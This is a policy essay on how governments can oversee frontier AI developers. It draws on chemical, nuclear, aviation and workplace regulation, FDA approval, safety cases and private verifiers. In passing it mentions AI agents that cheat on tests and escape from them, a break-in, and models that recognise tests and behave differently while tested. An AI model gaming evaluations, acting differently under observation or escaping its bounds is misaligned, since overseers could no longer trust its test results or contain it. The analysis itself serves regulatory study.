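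Christoph explains that the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it does so. If the developer offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. Anthropic's promises to Washington in June resemble such commitments but are not binding.

The Commission's only known steps so far are the August requests for information and its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Reports of these first months mention no fines or orders to withdraw a model. Christoph had argued beforehand that early requests to every company that signed the Code of Practice would make supervision routine and reveal gaps before they became accepted practice. The Commission has said that companies that did not sign, such as Meta, can expect more requests and more detailed ones.

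A few months without a fine would be normal for the Commission. Its rules for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023. It opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the platforms still changed their behaviour once they saw that the Commission would investigate. The comparison makes the AI Office look somewhat stronger than it is, because the platform team had more staff and could draw on years of experience in competition cases.

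The EU and the United States have so far shown opposite weaknesses. American officials removed a model within a day, using a law written for other purposes and without publishing their reasons. European officials have a clear power to do the same and a procedure for using it, but they have not yet had to decide quickly whether a model is too dangerous to sell. The European procedure allows time for dialogue, which may make it too slow in an emergency, but it would at least have given Anthropic the evidence against it.

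### California and New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state cannot enforce it yet. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. There is too little public evidence to judge how actively California has enforced it.

The best-known events of 2026 would have been a poor test of American transparency laws. Those laws apparently didn't cover OpenAI's agent incidents, and the Fable dispute was about whether a model should be on the market, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. A better test would be a case where a developer published a safety framework and then plainly failed to follow it. California could act on that without deciding for itself how dangerous the model was.

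## The record in chemicals, nuclear power, aircraft and workplace safety

AI companies have made public safety promises for only about three years, and governments have enforced frontier AI laws for less than one. Other hazardous industries have tried similar arrangements for decades, long enough for researchers to count injuries and measure pollution. American chemical companies wrote a safety code and for years let members assess their own compliance. Nuclear operators inspect one another, and a federal regulator oversees them too. Boeing employees do some of the government's checks on Boeing aircraft. California inspects workplaces, choosing some at random.

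### A code that members policed themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its reputation. Canadian companies responded in 1985 with a joint programme called Responsible Care. The American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

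Members agreed to ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each year members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The programme required no outside check. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for breaking the code.

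King and Lenox could test the programme because plants had been reporting their toxic emissions to the federal government since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Members of Responsible Care owned about a third of the plants. To compare a large paint factory with a small fertiliser plant, they:

1. Weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
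2. Predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry.
3. Subtracted the prediction from what the plant actually emitted. A positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than expected.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. They then improved more slowly, relative to their branch, than non-members did. This last result is shaky because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for lasting, unmeasured differences between companies, although that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox advised caution about claiming that the programme had made members worse, but were more confident that it hadn't made them better.

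Over the same period the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the programme's supporters could point to real progress. But most of the acceleration after 1990 came from non-members, whose annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. One possible reason is that campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

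### Why poor performers might join

Suppose outsiders can see whether a chemical company belongs to Responsible Care but not how well it manages its plants. If the programme neither screens applicants nor punishes failure, dirty companies have more reason to join than clean ones, which economists call adverse selection. A dirty company can use its membership to argue in court that it followed accepted practice, or to reassure its neighbours, while a clean company gains little because it has few accidents or lawsuits to fear. Once the dirty company has joined and the pressure on it eases, it may also make less effort than before, which economists call moral hazard.

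King and Lenox's findings could have more innocent explanations. Dirty companies have the most to learn from better-run ones, so they may have joined to improve. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tried to separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joins it. The study relied on the fact that when a company joins, all its plants become members. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, and its Louisiana plant may become a member even though nothing there has changed. The final version, from 2013, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. An earlier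 draft had found smaller increases, and only in some of its analyses, so the size of the effect depends on statistical choices. Neither the draft nor the final version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. By one method, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants between 1988 and 2001, a fall of 69%. Another method gave about 0.7. The benefit may not have lasted, because *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant reduction between 1995 and 2010. Either the programme lost its effect after the early years or the rest of the industry caught up.

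An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its staff, whereas most pollution harms the neighbours. That would explain why a voluntary code helped with explosions but not with pollution. The code spread good practice that companies already had reason to adopt, but it didn't make them pay for harm to outsiders. Voluntary AI standards may likewise do more for developers' customers than for outsiders.

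### Adding outside inspectors

Members were also supposed to be open with the public. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their policies, and only about one in ten answered them all. The association later introduced reviews by other companies and then, from 2005, required certification by independent auditors. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's findings, an industry representative replied that a modern management system had already replaced the old codes. According to a federal government report King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

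The evidence on certification is disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies before and after the change, at 821 plants, and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed small benefits. A likely reason is that auditors certified management practices, and a company can have a well-documented plan for reducing pollution without reducing it much.

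The industry's own figures look better. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members' rate of injury and illness has fallen by more than 26% since 2017 and is a fifth of the rate in manufacturing overall. The council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) adds that the most serious class of process accidents has fallen by 24%. These improvements are worthwhile, but the figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much the Responsible Care programme contributed. Most of the improvements also concern harms that fall partly on the companies themselves.

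A federal reporting law gave outsiders the emissions data they needed to discover that a voluntary programme wasn't working. King and Lenox noted that their research would have been almost impossible in many other industries. Anyone who wants to evaluate AI companies' promises in the same way will lack equivalent data.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The president's commission on the accident wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own. By December the operators had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs an American nuclear power station has belonged to it since. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes the change that followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. His title refers to the risk that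 one company's accident could turn the public against every operator.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. An INPO inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other operators for that inspection alone. INPO inspects every site once every two years, and each inspection takes five or six weeks, including two at the plant. The team studies equipment and records, how staff work together, and how operators handle a simulated emergency.

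INPO then gives the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president tells the chief executives every site's grade at a private meeting. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why at that meeting, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. When the commission wrote, there were 26 chief executives and 66 sites. About 40% of sites received a 1, 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

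These meetings seem to have changed what executives know about their own companies. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, ran one nuclear station and dozens of other power plants. He said he was "always clear" about what was happening at the nuclear units but less clear about two of his coal-fired ones, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Similar meetings could have helped OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when several of its teams each knew part of what its agents were doing but nobody senior knew all of it.

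The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can put pressure on its members through their insurer and the federal regulator, as well as through embarrassment. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that the operators' collective insurer can read INPO's inspection reports. If INPO suspended a member, the company would struggle to get the insurance that federal rules require. INPO had never needed to do so. It normally keeps its reports confidential, but it tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

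All this is expensive. In 2007 INPO had a budget of $81.6 million and about 360 staff. In 2006 operators also lent it more than 600 people for short visits. INPO's 2007 budget was more than five times CAISI's budget for 2026, even before adjusting for inflation, and it paid for overseeing 104 reactors whose basic designs hardly changed from year to year.

### How much of the improvement INPO can claim

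In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63% of the electricity it could have, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' radiation exposure and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

These figures come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own oversight after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Every operator joined INPO at once, so there are no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is a general difficulty with such programmes. Operators also had a financial reason to improve. Raising output from 63% to 91% of capacity gives the owner 44% more electricity to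 sell, and many of the faults that endanger a reactor also stop it from running.

Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a dangerous lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO later called this a defining moment that showed how safety culture can decay without enough attention. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to close for inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run into February. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government failures, had complained that 76 high-priority safety improvements remained undone across at least 62 plants. For 2024, the NRC placed 85 of 94 reactors in its top category and found only problems of low safety significance at the other nine, according to Nuclear News' *2025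 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

INPO is self-regulation in the sense that the industry writes the standards and carries out the inspections, but companies would still face action under the law without it. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, call the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also note that there were few nuclear operators and that government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers. INPO is therefore good evidence that an industry's own experts can inspect it rigorously, but poor evidence that they would do so if the government stayed away.

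The National Commission concluded that industry policing should supplement government oversight and never replace it, and cited two cases as warnings. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it a failure. Power companies managed their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan after federal regulators stepped back, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The National Commission chose these cases to support its argument, so they don't show how often self-policing fails.

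### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Under delegation, a regulator lets a company's own staff do part of the official checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on it for decades because, as in AI, few people have the expertise and the government can't match what companies pay them. The National Commission mentioned aviation's private engineers approvingly in 2011, the year Boeing launched the 737 MAX.

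Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. In September 2020 the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the fullest account of what Boeing knew. The table also draws on a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

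| Year | What Boeing knew or did | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, although official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds |
| 2013 | Staff noted that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training | A description of MCAS as an addition to an existing system |
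| 2016 | Engineers let MCAS operate at low speeds and move the tail much further | FAA test pilots knew, but key engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not |
| 2017 | Boeing learned that a warning about disagreeing sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft | Nothing until after the first crash |

The committee acknowledged that Boeing had no legal duty to report the 2012 simulator test. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra pilot training, because it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

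The way the FAA delegated work to Boeing employees made it easier for them to stay silent about problems. The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers, who answered to the agency for that work. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they answered to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this system, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those employees who replied said they had experienced possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

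But the FAA also failed when it had the facts. The committee described cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash happened three months later. Better disclosure might have led the FAA to demand a safer design before 2018, but after the first crash the agency mainly lacked the will to ground the aircraft.

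### Delegation since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a say over which of their employees do checks on its behalf, and banned companies from interfering with those employees. An expert review commissioned by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reforms had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but not eliminated them, partly because managers could still affect their pay. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Investigators blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers and criticised the FAA's oversight.

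The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. After the crashes, it took back the job of certifying each new MAX as safe to fly, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks. It had already renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years from June 2025. The FAA would need many more engineers to do this work itself, and it would have to hire most of them from the companies it oversees.

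A single organisation can separate safety from production. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. It then set up a system called SUBSAFE, and by 2011 it had never lost a submarine certified under it. The National Commission explains that the managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, while a third group checks compliance. Boeing's representatives formally had a similar role, but their careers depended on managers responsible for delivering aircraft.

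Even with the MAX crashes, flying has become much safer over the long run. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both crashes. This roughly 39-fold improvement came while regulators in the United States, the leading aircraft-making country, delegated much of their work.

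That record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not that delegation made it safe. Better engines, pilot training and air traffic control all helped, and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes so that every airline can learn from them. The 2009 change is also too recent, and new airliner designs are too rare, for the long-run figures to show much about its effect.

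### What happened when inspectors arrived at random

The effect of safety inspections is usually hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit the most dangerous workplaces, which may still have more injuries than average even after an inspection that did a lot of good. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random from lists of employers in hazardous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't.

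Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The larger fall in cost suggests that inspections prevented some serious injuries as well as minor ones. Both estimates have wide margins of error, because most workplaces have few injuries in a year. The researchers found no evidence that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, became worse credit risks, or were more likely to go out of business, though they could have missed a small effect on jobs.

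*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by the same researchers, found a similar effect nationwide, using a federal programme that had also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The paper estimated that the agency could have prevented about twice as many injuries by using the data it already held to choose workplaces better. An agency with too few staff may therefore gain a lot from knowing where to send them.

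An inspector who spends a day or two in a factory knows far less about it than its managers do, but has seen many other factories, knows what usually goes wrong, and can impose a fine. The visit may also give the managers a reason to deal with hazards they already knew about. Factory inspection is the clearest evidence that a regulator can be useful without knowing as much as the company. The evidence is limited, though, because it involves hazards like a missing saw guard, which an inspector can see and everyone agrees should be fixed.

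### How far the comparison with AI goes

The four industries differ from frontier AI in ways that affect both how well oversight works and how easily anyone can tell.

| | Number of companies | Failures to learn from | Usual measure of safety | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | About 1,500 in King and Lenox's sample | Emissions every year, occasional disasters | Toxic emissions, accidents | New processes over years |
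| Nuclear power | 26 operators in 2011 | Frequent minor faults, very few meltdowns | Automatic shutdowns, radiation exposure | The same reactors for decades |
| Large airliners | Two dominant makers | Many recorded incidents, few crashes | Deaths per boarding | About six years from launch to service for the MAX |
| Workplaces | Many thousands | Injuries every day | Injury rates and costs | Mostly slow |
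| Frontier AI | A handful | A growing number of incidents, no catastrophe | None that everyone accepts | Several new models a year |

The small number of developers makes something like INPO easier to organise. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could easily meet to hear how inspectors had graded each company's safety. Trouble at one company can also affect the others. Two weeks after the US government took Anthropic's models offline, OpenAI's own launch was restricted. But the developers compete much harder than the nuclear operators did when they founded INPO, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets. Competition law might also stop them from jointly punishing a member, which was one of the chemical association's difficulties. Rivalry needn't make such a body impossible, since INPO reported in 2007 that operators had kept sharing safety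 information after competition reached parts of the electricity market.

Having few companies also weakens the regulator. California can close a dangerous workshop without much effect on the state's economy. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so it is hard for the FAA to punish it severely, whether or not the company has captured the agency. A government that depends on two or three AI developers for its software and defence would be in a similar position.

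It will take far longer to find out whether AI rules prevent disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a new law halves it. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 36% without the law and 61% with it. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence that the law worked, and opponents could reasonably say that nothing would have happened anyway. Levine and his colleagues could measure a 9% change because injuries were common and they had 818 workplaces to compare.

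Nuclear and aviation regulators deal with this partly by studying minor failures. AI has plenty of these, such as the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by October 2026. Studying them is useful if the disasters that worry people have the same causes. An agent that escapes from a test while trying to cheat may reveal weaknesses that a more dangerous agent could also exploit. Such an escape is much weaker evidence about how likely someone is to use a model to make a weapon.

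A nuclear inspector also knows what a safe reactor does, but AI developers and officials haven't agreed how serious a safeguard bypass must be to count as unsafe, or how to measure a model's abilities. Factory managers can tidy up before an inspection, but they can't redesign the machines just for the visit. An AI model that recognises a test, however, may behave differently for as long as the test lasts. These problems make it harder for AI inspectors to work from a checklist, and would give companies more room to dispute the findings.

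Because models change so quickly, a thorough inspection every two years would mostly examine products that the company had already replaced. But much of what INPO inspects is the organisation, which changes more slowly than the models. This includes who hears about a problem, whether staff can stop work, and whether managers fix what the last inspection found. An outside inspector who didn't know how to train a frontier model could still have asked OpenAI, before the Hugging Face break-in, who had the authority to stop a test and what evidence they would need.

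## Ways to regulate with less knowledge than the regulated

A regulator who knows less than a developer can still be useful if someone better informed has a reason to produce evidence and someone independent has a reason to check it. Several arrangements aim to create these incentives, and they differ in what the regulator must know, who produces the evidence, who checks it and how they can fail.

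### Making the developer prove its case

In 1960 an American company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Neither the company nor Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, knew that the drug caused severe birth defects. But Kelsey thought the company's evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. By the time doctors discovered the link in late 1961, thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies in other countries, but the FDA had not approved it.

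Kelsey needed much less knowledge to recognise weak evidence than she would have needed to discover the danger herself. By law, the company couldn't sell the drug while she found its application incomplete. Drug companies still run and pay for the trials, and FDA staff check the results.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would need approval before training a model, releasing its weights or letting customers use it over the internet. Before starting development, they would also have to argue for the model's release.

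Requiring a company to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it gives the company a strong reason to run safety tests, and to invent better ones if the existing tests are poor. Suppose a developer expects to earn $3 billion from a model, and thorough tests would cost $200 million. Skipping the tests saves the developer $200 million if it may release the model untested, but loses it the $3 billion if it must first show that the model is safe enough. The rule also has a drawback for the public, because people who would have benefited from a safe model have to wait for it.

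The developer's evidence would probably take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A much simplified one for an AI model might contain:

1. **A claim.** Releasing this model will not give anyone serious help in making a biological weapon.
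2. **An argument.** The model could help if it had no safeguards, but the safeguards block nearly all attempts, and the company would fix any bypass before someone could finish a weapon.
3. **Evidence.** Outside testers failed to get useful help, the company fixed earlier bypasses within days, and biologists estimate that the work would take months.
4. **Conditions that would defeat the argument.** One might be a bypass that works for many kinds of request and stays open for more than a week.

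An official who couldn't build the model can still ask how much time the testers had, or whether the biologists assumed the weapon-maker had no AI help. The fourth item would have been useful in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government didn't begin arguing about how serious a bypass had to be until Amazon had found one.

A safety case is worth little if its writers already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and an independent adviser had raised no effective objection.

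AI models can recognise tests, so even an honest company with a large budget may be unable to prove that its model is safe. The regulator must then either keep the model off the market or accept evidence it knows is weak. Approval based on weak evidence could make customers overconfident.

The usual objection to approval is delay. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months. If an AI agency had begun a ten-month review of Fable 5 on the day of its release in June 2026, it would have finished in April 2027, five months after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Writing the rules can take even longer. Mark and Scher, who think approval is a sound policy, warn that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how changing one number in a federal air pollution standard took three years and involved 700,000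 public comments.

A law could set a deadline for each review, but it would also have to specify what happens when the agency misses it. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models through if developers may release them after the deadline, and its staff shortage will work like a ban if they must keep waiting. The agency therefore still needs capable reviewers even when developers bear the burden of proof. The FDA, for example, has several thousand people working on drugs.

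### Companies write the rules and the state enforces them

A regulator can tell a company which equipment to use or what result to achieve. It can also require the company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this third approach "management-based regulation" in 2003. They argued that it suits industries where companies differ too much for one technical standard and regulators can't easily measure the result. The United States regulates meat plants this way. Each plant identifies where contamination could occur and plans how to prevent it, and government inspectors check the plan and the records.

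Some evidence suggests that compulsory planning works. The economist Lori Bennear studied about 31,000 American factories after 14 states introduced planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Factories under these laws cut their toxic releases more than other factories did, though she could detect the effect for only about six years. The laws required planning but set no targets, so some companies presumably found savings or hazards they had never looked for.

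Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a stricter version, "enforced self-regulation", in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes its own rules, the state approves them, and breaking them is an offence. The company's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, but they must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. When the regulator finds a problem, it starts with persuasion, then moves to warnings, fines and eventually loss of the licence if the company doesn't improve.

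California's SB 53 includes only part of this approach. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't, but no official has to approve the framework first. The EU Code of Practice is closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's version, because companies that sign it send their frameworks to the AI Office, which can act if the measures fall short of the AI Act. In both places the developer does most of the technical work, but officials need to know enough to tell whether a framework commits the developer to anything meaningful and whether the developer is following it.

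The main weakness of enforcing companies' own safety promises is that a company can comply by promising less, and penalties for breaking promises give it a reason to make them vaguer. OpenAI's framework already lets it relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model, and Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause whether or not its rivals do. Even if California enforced both documents perfectly, it would hold the companies only to these weaker terms.

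A company may also write a good plan and ignore it. Illinois has gone furthest in trying to prevent this. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, closely follows the California and New York laws but adds a required outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have suitable experience and gets access to all the materials it needs (DLA Piper, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

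According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the auditor checks whether a company met its own standards. A company with low standards could therefore pass. Certification of chemical companies had much the same weakness. Auditors approved management practices, and researchers could detect no effect on pollution. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but the state removed it during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

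### Licensed private verifiers

Hadfield and Clark's "regulatory markets" would take the job of writing the standards away from the company. The system would work in four steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at a bank.
2. Private regulators develop ways of achieving that result, and apply for licences by showing that their methods work.
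3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed private regulator.
4. The government audits the private regulators and can withdraw their licences.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools for supervision, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. They doubt that governments would build such tools themselves. A private regulator could also work in many countries under a licence from each. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. Eric Schmidt argued in 2023 that the industry should set its own limits, but by January 2024 he was recommending a market of AI testing companies.

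Under this plan officials need to know whether a private regulator has succeeded, but not how to make a model safe. They can measure success against fraud by counting fraudulent transactions, but counting doesn't work for AI catastrophes, because a private regulator whose clients have gone five years without one may be excellent or merely lucky. Officials would have to judge the private regulator's methods instead, so much of the capability gap would remain.

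In June 2026 two members of the US Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a similar proposal in a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to examine developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". In July they introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would have a new under secretary at the Commerce Department do the licensing. The bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

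The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates whether a developer follows its own framework from whether that framework is good enough, two questions the Illinois audit does not separate. A developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit of its compliance with its framework. A developer with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge the framework itself. The verifier would examine both internal and public models, and would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone down the findings first.

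Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, who would have the specialists, but could ignore the advice. The secretary could then restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, or 90 days with a written finding, and the order would have to state the conditions for ending it. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic had no such procedure in June 2026.

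The bill has two weaknesses that more staff wouldn't fix. It defines a model as acceptably safe if it has enough protection for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Deciding how much risk of mass death to accept for a given benefit is a moral and political judgment, and Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to make such choices. Under the bill, the under secretary would have to approve each verifier's methods, but the verifier would decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk.

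It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year fell below that threshold. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers keep needing less computation to build capable models, the verifiers could have fewer of the important models to examine. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules of this kind, including the Illinois audit.

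Private verifiers may appeal to people who, like Gadinis, don't want the White House to control AI oversight. As Caputo explains, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that Congress can't protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. But verifiers would be only partly insulated from the White House, because they would depend on licences from an official who also serves the president.

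### When Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

Under most of these plans, the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The problem could be especially bad in AI because verifiers would have so few clients. A verifier with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

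The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to hire certified auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

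In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audit reports unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

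The researchers and the board then tried a different system at about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

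Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

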